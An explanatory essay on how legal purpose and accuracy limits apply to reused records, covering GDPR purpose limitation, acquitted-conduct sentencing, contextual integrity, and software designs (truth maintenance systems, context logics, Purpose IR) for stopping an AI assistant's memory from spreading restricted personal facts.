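In April 2024, the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges use to calculate a sentencing range, voted to exclude acquitted conduct from the calculation. The vote was unanimous, according to the law firm Bradley's *Not Guilty Means Not Guilty* (2024). The Commission's *Amendment 826*, which took effect that November, says the change is needed to promote respect for the law, and cites concerns about fairness and the role of the jury. It does not argue that judges were getting the facts wrong. In the terms of the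 chair example, the exclusion is a permission limit, because it applies however strong the evidence is.

The change affects few people. Federal judges sentenced 62,529 people in the 2022 fiscal year, and only 286 of them had gone to trial and been acquitted of at least one charge or convicted only of a lesser charge. That is less than 0.5% of the total, but about 18% of those sentenced after a trial.

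The amendment does not cover acquittals in state courts, or conduct that also helps establish a charge on which the defendant was convicted. It applies only to the guideline range, and leaves judges their statutory power to consider a defendant's conduct when they choose the actual sentence. In April 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, repeated its rule that judges may consider acquitted conduct if the government proves it by a preponderance of the evidence.

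### Questions for a recorded finding

Anyone who finds a conclusion in an old file can ask much the same questions these courts ask. The table applies those questions to the employee's disability insurance claim, where the company recorded only that she "has back trouble".

| Legal condition | Question to ask of the record | Answer for the insurance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Same issue | Did the earlier decision settle the question that matters now? | No. The insurer needs to know whether she can work and how long the condition will last. |
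| Actually litigated | Did anyone dispute or check the claim? | No. The company took her word for it. |
| Necessary to the judgment | Did the earlier decision depend on the claim being true? | No. The company's policy required only that she say so. |
| Opportunity and incentive | Did the party who would now lose by it have a chance and a good reason to contest it? | No. The insurer took no part, and even the company had only a few hundred dollars at stake. |
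| Standard and burden of proof | Was the standard at least as high, and did the same side have to meet it? | She had to make the request in both cases, but the insurer's standard is much higher. |
| Procedure | Can the new decision-maker check the claim more thoroughly? | Yes. The insurer can ask for a medical examination. |
| Right of appeal | Could someone have had a mistake corrected? | Perhaps, but nobody had a reason to look for one. |
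| Changed circumstances | Has anything relevant changed since? | Possibly. Her back may have improved or got worse. |

The insurer should therefore neither treat the record as settling the claim in her favour nor hold her to it. If she mentioned only some stiffness when she asked for the chair, she may have been in much worse pain and seen no need to describe it, just as the airline did not appeal the $35,000 judgment. The record is still some evidence that she complained about her back months before she applied for insurance.

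## What does data protection law require when personal data are reused?

If the employee worked in the European Union, her company would have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) whenever it reused the chair record, even if no dispute reached a tribunal. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers *personal data*, meaning information about an identifiable person. It binds the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Processing includes almost anything an organisation can do with data, such as storing, consulting or combining them.

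Under the principle of *purpose limitation* in Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) (*Digi*), the Court of Justice of the EU explained that an organisation must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and state them clearly. The company should therefore have decided what the chair record was for before the assistant saved it. European regulators have long considered phrases such as "future research" too vague.

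The new purpose must be compatible with the old one but need not be identical. If it is compatible, the GDPR's preamble says the company can rely on its original legal ground for collecting the data. The company must still tell the employee about the new purpose before reusing the data.

### From a chair to a warehouse

Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible. Suppose the manager wants the assistant to use the chair record when it ranks staff for the warehouse posting.

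The company has to consider any link between the two purposes. In *Digi*, the Court looked for a link that was specific, logical and sufficiently close. Choosing a footrest has that kind of link to choosing a chair, but the fact that employers choose both furniture and staff is only a weak connection.

The context in which the data were collected also matters, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation. The employee depends on the company for her salary, and she mentioned her back while asking for office equipment. She could reasonably expect the company to use this information when she next needed equipment, but not when it was choosing people for a job.

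Another factor is the nature of the data. Back trouble is health information, a *special category* of data with extra protection under Article 9. The company can process it only on one of a short list of grounds, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law. Strictly speaking, it needed one of these grounds even when it used the information for the chair.

The company must also consider the consequences for her. A footrest would make her more comfortable, while the ranking could keep her from getting a posting she wanted.

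The last factor is whether there are safeguards, such as encryption or *pseudonymisation*, which replaces names with codes. Encryption would keep outsiders from reading the record but would not stop the manager from using it. Pseudonymisation would not help either, because the ranking has to identify her.

All five factors count against the ranking, and most of them favour the footrest. Other cases are harder, because the GDPR gives the factors no weights and allows organisations to consider other factors too. If the company wanted to use the chair records to decide which offices should get adjustable desks, the two purposes would be closely linked and the consequences harmless, but the data would still concern people's health. The case for compatibility would be much stronger if the assistant counted requests per office and left out the names.

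### Consent, law and research

The company can skip the compatibility test if the employee consents to the new use. But consent must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that most employees are free to refuse their employer. Her consent might therefore be invalid even if she signed a form letting the manager use her record in the ranking.

The company can also skip the test if an EU or national law provides for the new use, as long as that law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest. A law on criminal investigations might allow the police to obtain records that a company collected for another purpose.

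Under the research exception in Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific or historical research, statistics or archiving in the public interest is not incompatible with the original purpose if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. The company could use this exception to study how common back trouble is among its staff. But the GDPR's preamble explains that an organisation with a statistical purpose does not use the results, or the data behind them, to make decisions about particular people, so the exception would not help the manager.

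### When is a record accurate?

Purpose limitation restricts the permitted uses of a record, however well supported the record is. The GDPR also sets an evidential limit. Article 5(1)(d) requires an organisation to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". A record can therefore be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another.

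The Court of Justice applied this idea to an Irish accountancy exam in *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). A candidate cannot ask the examiners to correct his wrong answers as inaccurate data, because they were collected to find out what he knew at the time, and his mistakes help to show that. The same answers would be inaccurate if someone copied them into a textbook.

Two other rules have a similar effect. Article 5(1)(c) requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose. A note that reads "has back trouble" is adequate for ordering a chair but not for deciding a disability claim. Article 16 lets people have incomplete data about them completed, taking the purpose into account.

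None of these rules sets a probability threshold, such as requiring an insurer to have a credence of 0.9 in a fact before using it, and an organisation could comply with the GDPR and still make poor decisions from weak evidence. But the wording of a record affects whether it stays accurate when reused. "She said she had back trouble when she asked for a chair" remains accurate in any file, even if the shorter entry "has back trouble" would be false.

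### A forgotten copy

*Digi* concerned one of Hungary's largest internet and television providers. After a server failure in April 2018, the company copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to the data of around 322,000 people and told the company. Digi fixed the fault, deleted the test database and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints, or about 248,000 euros.

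The Court held that copying data into a new database is further processing, even if the data never leave the company. Digi argued that it made the copy to keep its customers' data available until it had corrected the errors, and that this was part of the original purpose of supplying them with a service. The regulator argued that testing was a separate purpose. The Court treated testing as separate but pointed to a specific link with the original purpose, since errors in the database could disrupt the service the customers were paying for. Customers could also expect this kind of use, and nothing in the case file suggested that the data were sensitive or that the testing itself had harmed anyone. The Court left the final decision on compatibility to the judges in Budapest.

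Even when the new purpose is compatible, the separate principle of *storage limitation* restricts how long a company may keep the copy. Digi could keep the test database only for as long as the tests and corrections required. The Court considered it irrelevant that the company had forgotten about the database.

The ruling limits how long a company can keep notes in an assistant's persistent memory. If an assistant saves a note in order to buy a chair, the company needs a reason to keep the note after the chair arrives, such as handling a later request for a footrest. If no permitted use remained, restricting the note's use with a scope tag would not be enough. The company would have to delete the note, even though the evidence in it might help someone answer a later question.

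### What the assistant works out for itself

An assistant may also store conclusions it has inferred, such as "should not lift heavy boxes". In *Nowak*, the Court held that opinions and assessments are personal data if they relate to a particular person. The company therefore needs a lawful purpose both for drawing such a conclusion and for using it later. At least in principle, purpose limitation covers derivative use, so the manager cannot avoid it by using the conclusion about boxes and leaving out the remark about her back.

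The Court went further in a 2022 case from Lithuania, where officials had to publish declarations that named their partners. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the Court treated the name as special category data. By the same reasoning, an order for a chair with extra back support might count as health data even if the employee never explained why she wanted it.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people better against the collection of their data than against the conclusions organisations draw from them. When an inference could seriously affect someone, they want the organisation to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and whether the method is accurate and reliable. In effect, the organisation would have to address both a permission limit (whether it may use the data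 this way) and an evidential limit (whether the data support the inference).

Regulators have begun to consider these problems for *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. Isabel Barberá's 2025 report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, covers the privacy risks of language models, including agents and their memory. In January 2026 Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a report on agents, though not as formal guidance. The regulator warned that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly to leave room for open-ended tasks, and that agents may infer sensitive information unintentionally. A company that gave its assistant the single purpose of "helping with office work" would have specified very little, because that would cover the chair, the ranking and the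 insurance claim. It could state a purpose for each task instead.

### Training before anyone knows the use

Developers train general-purpose language models before customers have decided how to use them, often with data collected for another reason. Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that businesses rarely collect transaction histories or loyalty-card records in order to train models. France's regulator has suggested that a developer who cannot list every later use should at least describe the type of model and its foreseeable functions, such as translating or summarising text. Such a description is more specific than "developing AI", but it would still allow someone to summarise a personnel file for almost any decision.

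In December 2024 the EDPB issued an opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a law firm's summary, lists three questions the opinion addresses: when a model is anonymous, how an organisation can rely on *legitimate interest*, and how a developer's unlawful training of a model affects its later uses. Legitimate interest is a ground for processing data without consent, unless the person's interests and rights override those of the organisation.

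The EDPB says that a model trained on personal data may still contain some of those data, even though it consists of numbers. To treat the model as anonymous, a developer must show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it. If the developer can show this, unlawful training need not make later use of the model unlawful. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that this depends on the later use involving no personal data. If a company uses such a model on its job applicants, it must follow the GDPR for the applicants' data, but not for the data of the people in the training set.

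The Opinion does not settle when training is compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. Velli (2024) notes that the EDPB did not intend a complete analysis of the GDPR, and it left national regulators to apply the Article 6(4) test.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier think the GDPR leaves a serious gap here. In one example from their project, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, psychiatric patients volunteer recordings of their speech so that medical researchers can train a model to detect depression. Many patients agree because they want to improve diagnosis. An employer could then use the model to screen job applicants, or an insurer could use it to set premiums. If the model is anonymous, the purpose for which the patients volunteered their recordings no longer restricts its use.

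Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, propose extending purpose limitation beyond personal data to trained models and anonymised training data. Their German article, *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), adds that developers would have to state a model's purposes in advance, and that these would have to be compatible with the purposes for which the training data were collected. The restriction would last for the model's whole life.

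This would protect the job applicants, whom the patients' rights do not cover because the applicants contributed no recordings. It would also stop some poorly supported uses. Fewer job applicants than patients are depressed, so the detector's positive results would be less reliable among applicants.

The proposal fits a depression detector better than a general-purpose model. If regulators accepted "producing text" as a purpose, the restriction would rule out almost no uses, and if they insisted on a narrow purpose, nobody could lawfully offer a general-purpose model. An employer could also avoid the restriction by having a similar detector trained on recordings that people had sold for any use. A rule against screening applicants for depression would cover both detectors. But lawmakers would have to foresee each harmful use, while a restriction attached to the model would cover uses nobody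 had thought of.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The amendments had not become law by early December 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had expected to agree its position in June, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The Council announced that it had agreed its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should have its own position in February 2027. Only then can the Council and Parliament start negotiating. *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, counts more than 1,000 amendments on privacy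 proposed in Parliament.

The main proposed change to the rules on further processing concerns research. Article 5(1)(b) currently provides that reuse for research, statistics or public archives should not count as incompatible. Under a June draft of the Council's position, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), such reuse would count as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", subject to suitable safeguards. The draft presents this as a restatement of existing law, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, wrote in 2020 that the present wording was not a general authorisation to reuse data for research.

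The effect would depend on what counts as research. The June draft describes it as autonomous and independent work that aims to add to society's knowledge, follows the methods and ethics of its field, and produces verifiable results. Companies may do such research and profit from it. A company that studied back injuries and published its methods might qualify, but one that used its chair records to improve its own staffing software probably would not.

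The draft also contains a limited exception for special category data that end up in an AI system's training data by accident. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal were impossible or far too burdensome, they would have to prevent *disclosure*, where an output states the restricted fact, and stop the system from using the data to produce outputs. The second duty covers *influence*, where a fact changes an output whether or not the output states it. The exception does not cover sensitive information that someone gives an AI system while using it, so it would not apply to what the employee told the assistant.

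Most public debate has been about other changes. The Commission wanted to make clear that data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if somebody else can. Such an organisation could then reuse the data without regard to purpose limitation. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the present definition after the EU's data protection authorities warned that the change would narrow it significantly. The Council also dropped a separate provision on legitimate interest for AI, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which describes a compromise text from May. Developers could still rely on the existing ground in Article 6, but Rudl considers it shaky.

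Supporters argue that clearer rules would cut costs and help European companies compete. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at 5 billion euros by 2029. Some industry groups thought the Council was giving up too much of the original plan, and FEDMA, in *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), urged it not to sacrifice competitiveness for a quick agreement. A hospital that wants to use old patient records for research would no longer have to guess how a regulator would weigh five factors.

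The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the Council's early deletions but argued in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that lawmakers should still reject the whole proposal, because the remaining changes could weaken safeguards in practice. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. One concern is the right to ask an organisation what data it holds about you, which Uber drivers have used to defend their rights at work. Under the June draft, an organisation could refuse such a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employee who suspected that the chair record had affected the warehouse ranking would need this right to find out. If she also wanted evidence for a discrimination claim, the company might call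 her request an abuse, and courts would have to decide whether it was.

### Nissenbaum's contextual integrity

Purpose limitation starts from what an organisation announces when it collects data, whereas Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology, starts from what people normally expect in a particular part of life. She set out her theory of *contextual integrity* in a 2004 article and a book, *Privacy in Context* (2010). Her main claim is that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, so sharing a fact can respect privacy, and privacy can be violated even when the fact stays within one organisation.

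The norms for a flow of information depend on the actors (the subject, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information passes from one to another. Information might pass in confidence, for example, or because a law requires it. Researchers have since built tests for language models on these parameters. In the chair example, they look like this:

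| Parameter | Chair request | Warehouse ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | The employee |
| Sender | The employee | The assistant |
| Recipient | The staff who buy furniture | The manager choosing staff |
| Type of information | Back trouble | Back trouble |
| Transmission principle | She offers it to get help | He obtains it without asking her |

The information is the same in both cases, but the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle have changed. Nissenbaum treats a departure from established norms as a reason to object, but not a decisive one, because existing norms can be unjust or out of date. She also asks whether the new flow would serve people's interests, wider moral and political values, and the aims of the context. For example, a hospital that starts sending test results to patients' phones breaks with custom, but it may serve the aims of medicine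 better.

Contextual integrity differs from purpose limitation mainly in who sets the limit. If a company's privacy notice listed "furniture and staffing decisions", both purposes would be stated from the start and the compatibility test might never arise, though other GDPR rules, including those on fairness and health data, could still prohibit the staffing use. Under contextual integrity, the notice would matter much less, because few employees expect a request for a chair to affect their next posting. But a regulator can compare a use with a written purpose more easily than with a social norm, especially for AI assistants, which are too new for people to have settled expectations about them.

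Purpose limitation applies more directly than Nissenbaum's theory when one person makes both decisions. If the same manager approves chairs and ranks staff, the fact about the employee's back need not pass to anyone new, but the manager would still be using it for another purpose. Someone applying Nissenbaum's theory could treat the manager's two roles as two recipients, though this stretches the idea of an information flow.

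Contextual integrity also has no counterpart to the GDPR's accuracy rule. Sending the chair record to the benefits office would probably be an appropriate flow, because the employee filed the claim herself, but the office could not use the theory to decide whether the record is strong enough evidence.

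## How can software stop a restricted fact from spreading?

European purpose limits cover both personal data and the conclusions an assistant draws from them. To respect those limits, the company has to know which of its stored conclusions came from the chair record. Ordinary memory software can lose this information within a few steps.

Suppose the assistant's first note reads "said she had back trouble when asking for a chair, 3 March, not checked". At the end of the month, a routine job condenses the assistant's notes to save space, and this one becomes "has a back problem" in the employee's profile. In May, a colleague asks who could help with an office move. The assistant reads the profile, leaves her off the list and saves a new note, "best suited to desk work". In June, the manager asks for the warehouse ranking. The assistant finds the May note and puts her near the bottom.

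This is contamination, and no single step looks like a mistake. The summary left out the source and the purpose, and the conclusion left out the medical content. In June, a filter that searched the assistant's input for health information would find nothing in the May note. Deleting the March note would not help either, because the software no longer links it to the May note. If the employee complained, nobody could tell whether "best suited to desk work" came from her back problem, a performance review or her own stated preference.

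### Recording the reasons

Researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s with programs that relied on assumptions. When an assumption turned out to be wrong, the program had to withdraw everything that followed from it. Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system* (1979) made this possible by storing a justification with each conclusion.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes how Doyle's system worked. One component draws inferences and reports each one to a second, which keeps the records. Every claim is either "in", if the program currently accepts it, or "out", if the program has no current reason to. A justification has two lists of other claims and is valid when everything on the first list is in and everything on the second is out. The second list allows default assumptions. For example, "can help with lifting" could be in for every employee as long as "has a back problem"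 is out.

In such a system, the justification for "best suited to desk work" would list "has a back problem", whose own justification would list the employee's remark. If someone withdrew the remark, the system would drop both conclusions unless another valid justification supported them. The system also rejects circular support, so it would not accept two notes that cite only each other. This would be a useful safeguard for an assistant that rereads its own notes and writes new ones from them.

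Doyle's system keeps only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. When a contradiction appears, it looks for an assumption to give up. That suits belief but not acceptance as Bratman describes it, because his builder would have to drop either the $52,000 figure in her budget or the $44,000 figure in her bet.

### De Kleer's labels

Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox, designed a system that lets programs work with several incompatible sets of assumptions at once. It gives each claim a *label* that lists every minimal set of assumptions from which the claim follows, rather than marking the claim in or out. He called each of these sets an *environment*. The system also keeps a list of *nogoods*, which are sets whose assumptions contradict each other.

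When a conclusion needs two premises, the system merges each environment of one premise with each environment of the other. It then discards any merged set that contains a nogood or a smaller set that is already enough to support the conclusion. In one of de Kleer's examples, the program infers y = 0 from x + y = 1 and x = 1. The letters A to E stand for assumptions, and {A, B, E} is a nogood.

| Environment for x + y = 1 | Environment for x = 1 | Merged set | Result |
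|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Keep |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | Discard, because it contains {A, B, E} |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | Discard, because {A, B, C} is enough |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Keep |

So y = 0 holds in any consistent context that includes A, B and C, or B, C, D and E. To check whether a claim holds in a context, the program only has to determine whether the context includes one of the sets in the claim's label. The builder could keep both her figures by tying each to its own assumption and recording the two assumptions as a nogood. The program would then never combine the two figures.

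The same check could enforce a purpose limit, although de Kleer did not design it for that. Each source would count as an assumption, and each purpose would have a list of the sources it may draw on. The label of "has a back problem" is {remark}. Furniture decisions may use the remark, so they may use the claim. The list for the warehouse ranking does not include the remark, so the ranking may not use the claim or anything that follows only from it. If a company doctor later examines the employee to see whether she is fit for the posting, the label becomes {remark}, {examination}. The ranking can then use the claim because the examination supports it.

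This bookkeeping can take a lot of computation. With 1,000 assumptions there are 2^1000 possible contexts, though de Kleer argued that a program rarely has to consider more than a small part of them. Deletion is harder because removing a justification can mean recomputing every label in the system. He therefore recommended attaching an extra assumption to any justification that someone might later want to withdraw, and declaring that assumption contradictory when the time comes. A company would have to attach this assumption when it saved a note that it might later have to stop using. The data would also remain in the system, which may not satisfy a law that requires erasure.

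A more serious difficulty for today's assistants is that both systems depend on an accurate report of each inference and its premises, which a language model doesn't provide. When the assistant wrote "best suited to desk work", its input may have contained forty notes, and the model's account of which ones affected that conclusion could be wrong. The surrounding software has a record only of what was in the input. It can treat all forty notes as premises, which is safe but records many dependencies that don't exist.

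### Contexts and microtheories

Software can also keep claims in separate compartments and let a claim leave only when a rule allows it. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, proposed a notation for this in *Notes on Formalizing Context* in the early 1990s, in which ist(c, p) means that the claim p is true in the context c. For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, while "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice" is true in the context of American legal history. A program can enter a context, reason as if its claims were true, and leave with a conclusion still tied to that context.

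The program needs a *lifting rule* to move a claim into another context, and the rule often has to change the claim's wording. In McCarthy's example, the US Air Force and General Electric each have a database of jet engine prices. The prices rest on different assumptions about spare parts and warranties, so a program that compared only the numbers would find errors where there were none. McCarthy would create a third context that states what each price includes, and write rules that translate both databases into it. A similar rule for the chair record could turn "has back trouble" into "said in March that she had back trouble" whenever the claim left the furniture context.

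McCarthy also considered a program that stops weighing a claim and starts relying on it. In an outer context, the program stores the claim with the reasons for believing it. Once it commits to the claim, it enters an inner context that contains only the bare statement, much as Cohen's premises no longer show how probable they are. If the program draws a further conclusion there and then leaves the inner context, McCarthy says the conclusion "needs to acquire a suitable pedigree", which the assistant's May note lacked. McCarthy called his proposals incomplete and tentative, and did not specify how to work out the pedigree.

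The largest early test of contexts was Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that people have been writing by hand since 1984. *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998) explains that by 1989 Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, and Lenat's team found it increasingly difficult to fit them all into a single world. They divided the database into hundreds of contexts, which Cyc's developers call *microtheories*. Cycorp's glossary entry *Microtheory* defines the term as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions, with each assertion in exactly one microtheory.

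Lenat acknowledges that the first version worked badly. Lifting claims from one context to another took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial cases. Since claims could seldom move, people had little reason to write down what each context assumed, and they rarely did. They also found it hard to decide which context a new assertion belonged in.

Cyc missed some correct conclusions. If one context contained "P implies Q" and another contained P, a query in a third context might not return Q, because Cyc could not import both. In the chair example, a safety microtheory might contain the rule that people with back trouble need help with heavy deliveries, while the fact about the employee's back trouble was in the furniture microtheory. A safety check would then miss her, even if she would have welcomed the help.

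Lenat proposed describing each context by its position on twelve dimensions, including time, place, topic and justification. Software could then work out where a claim applies without a separate rule for every pair of contexts. That might make lifting less work, but somebody would still have to supply the positions. People could lack an incentive to add scope tags, the same problem Lenat describes, because the person who orders a chair gains nothing by recording limits that will matter only to someone else, months later.

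### What a conclusion inherits

If every stored claim has a scope tag, the software also needs rules for tagging the conclusions it draws from those claims. A conclusion that needs several premises should be used only for purposes permitted for all of them. Suppose the employee's remark may be used for furniture and workstation changes, and the office floor plan may be used for those purposes and for fire safety. A conclusion that needs both, such as which desk should get the new chair, may be used for furniture and workstation changes but not for fire safety. Without this rule, anyone could escape a restriction by adding a less restricted premise.

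A conclusion may be used for any purpose that every premise in at least one of its derivations permits. Software can compute these purposes by taking the intersection within each derivation and then the union across derivations. De Kleer's labels already have the right structure, since each environment is one derivation traced back to its sources.

The second derivation has to be independent of the restricted fact, as prosecutors have to prove under *Kastigar*, but a justification does not record enough to show that. If the company sent the employee to a doctor only because the assistant remembered the chair, the doctor's report supports "has a back problem" without citing her remark, so a truth maintenance system would treat the report as a separate source. To catch this derivative use, the software would also have to record why someone looked for the evidence.

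Repeatedly intersecting permitted purposes can leave a conclusion that nobody may use for anything. Suppose one note may be used for furniture and safety decisions, another for safety and payroll, and a third for payroll and furniture. Any two share a purpose, but no purpose is common to all three. The problem gets worse when software has to treat everything in a model's input as a premise. If a summary draws on 20 notes, each with an independent 90% chance of permitting a given purpose, the chance that the summary permits it is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Notes about the same office would probably have similar permissions, which would improve the odds, but a few rounds of summarising could still fill the memory with unusable text.

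The company could reduce this loss by summarising notes together only if they have the same permitted purposes. It could also ask people for wider permission, or write rules that exempt certain conclusions from the limits on their premises. "The third floor needs four adjustable desks" comes from four people's health information, but it names none of them, and a rule could allow its use in budget planning. Somebody would have to check that the floor has enough people to hide who the four are. The software should also distinguish an empty list of purposes from a missing tag. If it treated both as "no restrictions", it would allow any use of conclusions that have no permitted purposes.

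Software needs another rule for evidential strength, because a conclusion can be weaker than its weakest premise. Premises that are each likely can be much less likely to all be true, like the ten facts the company checked before sending an employee abroad. If the software doesn't know how the errors are related, it can guarantee only that the probability of all the premises being true is at least one minus the sum of their error probabilities. For two premises that each have a probability of 0.9, that minimum is 0.8.

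The 0.8 is a minimum for the conclusion because the employee might be unable to lift boxes for another reason, such as a bad shoulder. But it is a minimum only if the inference is certain. "People with back trouble can't lift boxes" has many exceptions, so the software should count it as another premise with its own chance of being wrong.

Shared sources matter when several derivations support one conclusion. Suppose the assistant concludes that the warehouse posting would hurt the employee's back. It has two derivations, which both rely on her remark that she has back trouble. One adds that the job involves lifting, and the other that it involves hours on a forklift. Her remark has a probability of 0.85, and the two facts about the job have a probability of 0.9 each. If all three are independent, each derivation has a probability of 0.765. Treating the derivations as independent would give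 a probability of 1 − 0.235², or about 0.94, that at least one is sound. But both fail if she has no back trouble, so the correct figure is 0.85 × 0.99, or about 0.84. The mistake would put the claim above a threshold of 0.9. De Kleer's labels would prevent it, because the remark would appear in both environments.

### Purpose-based access control

Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li's *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems* (2008) describes a database that labels each piece of data with its permitted purposes and, where necessary, its forbidden ones. The purposes form a hierarchy, so permission for "office equipment" would cover "chairs". Each request also has a purpose, and the database returns only the data whose labels allow that purpose. To stop people from stating whatever purpose is convenient, the system limits the purposes a person can state according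 to her role in the organisation.

Such a database would not give the chair record to a manager who asked for data for staff selection. But it checks requests only when data leave the database. If a furniture officer legitimately reads the record and writes "best suited to desk work" in another file, the new entry has no label unless she adds one. AI agents constantly write such entries, as plans, summaries and messages to other agents.

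### Purpose IR

*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to control what an agent keeps after reading something. In the paper's main example, a user asks, "Do I have a meeting reminder?" To answer, the agent may have to read a notification that contains the sender's name, the time, the place and a phone number. These details can all help it recognise a reminder, but the user asked only for a yes or no. If the agent saves a summary of the notification, the details may remain in its memory and reach later tasks.

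Chen and colleagues therefore separate *evidence authority* (permission to inspect information to carry out a task) from *release authority* (permission to pass information into the agent's reusable records). A filter that keeps whatever is relevant to the task does not separate the two, since the phone number may be relevant evidence but still not belong in the answer.

"IR" stands for *intermediate representation*, a form into which a compiler translates instructions before a computer runs them. A small language model with 0.8 billion parameters reads the user's request, but none of the data, and suggests what information the task needs. The suggestion does not itself authorize anything. An ordinary program, the compiler, turns it into a graph and checks it. The compiler rejects graphs with loops or undefined references, as well as vague targets such as "message body", which would let almost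 anything through.

For the request "Send the meeting link and meeting time to my assistant", the graph has four nodes:

| Node | What it does | What it may read |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | Gets the meeting link | The original data |
| Leaf | Gets the meeting time | The original data |
| Derived node | Combines the link and the time | The results of the two leaves |
| Sink | Sends the combination to the assistant | The result of the derived node |

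Only leaves can read the original data, and only sinks can release anything. The derived node can't retrieve the phone number from the message because it has no access to the message. When the agent has finished, the software builds a new record from only the sinks' outputs. If the data are ambiguous, for example because two different links appear where the graph specifies one, the software withholds the result.

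Chen and colleagues prove two properties of this design. One, *release confinement*, means that every fact in the new record comes from a sink and can be traced back only to information the graph authorised for that sink. They prove this by tracing each released fact back through the graph to a leaf or a fixed value written into the graph.

*Purpose noninterference* means that if every leaf that feeds a sink gives the same result for two sets of data, the facts in the new record are also the same. A reminder from a dentist and a reminder from a lawyer both give "yes", so the record cannot depend on which one arrived. In the proof, equal leaves give equal derived nodes, which give equal sinks. The property limits influence as well as disclosure, because the lawyer's name cannot change the stored facts even indirectly. It does not cover how the agent chooses tools or plans steps, which happens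 outside the graph.

Both proofs assume that each leaf extracts only what it is supposed to and that the software builds the record only from the sinks. The noninterference proof also assumes that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Neither proof shows that the graph matches the request. If the compiler misread the request about the reminder and added a sink for the meeting's location, the software would release the location and both properties would still hold.

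The main experiment used 1,200 cases, divided equally among three frameworks for building agents. It measured how often the stored record left out unauthorised content, how often it kept the result the task required, and how often it did both.

| Method | Left out unauthorised content | Kept the required result | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
| Small model filters the record using the task's wording | 96.2% | 26.5% | 25.3% |
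| Fides, which tracks and restricts information flow | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Purpose IR beat Fides, the best alternative, by 27.5 percentage points, almost entirely because it kept more useful results. The two were about equally good at leaving things out. Chen and colleagues built the Fides version themselves and gave it the same 0.8-billion-parameter model for inspecting data, so the comparison does not show how well Fides would perform with a stronger model.

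The graph contributed nothing to this lead. None of the 1,200 cases required combining values or passing them through several steps, and when Chen and colleagues replaced the graph with a flat list of permitted fields, the scores were identical. Most of the lead came from two other parts of the system. Removing the step that goes back to the original data for a missing value cut the share of cases with the required result from 83.3% to 13.5%. Removing the rule that builds the record only from sinks cut the share free of unauthorised content from 99.6% to 34.9%.

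Chen and colleagues tested the graph on 300 further requests that did require several steps. A 0.8-billion-parameter model led to a correct graph in 194 of them, and a 27-billion-parameter model in 288. On the 30 most complicated requests, the smaller model led to 12 correct graphs and the larger one to 22. None of the 300 cases leaked anything, so the wrong graphs caused only wrong or missing results.

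The system did less well at privacy on PrivacyLens, an outside benchmark of 493 cases in which an agent must act, for example by sending a message. Purpose IR had the highest share of actions that were both helpful and free of leaks, 77.3% against 66.9% for the next best method. But 13.4% of its actions leaked something, compared with 4.1% for Fides, which was much less helpful. The two proofs do not rule out such leaks, because a graph can authorise more than the people concerned would consider appropriate.

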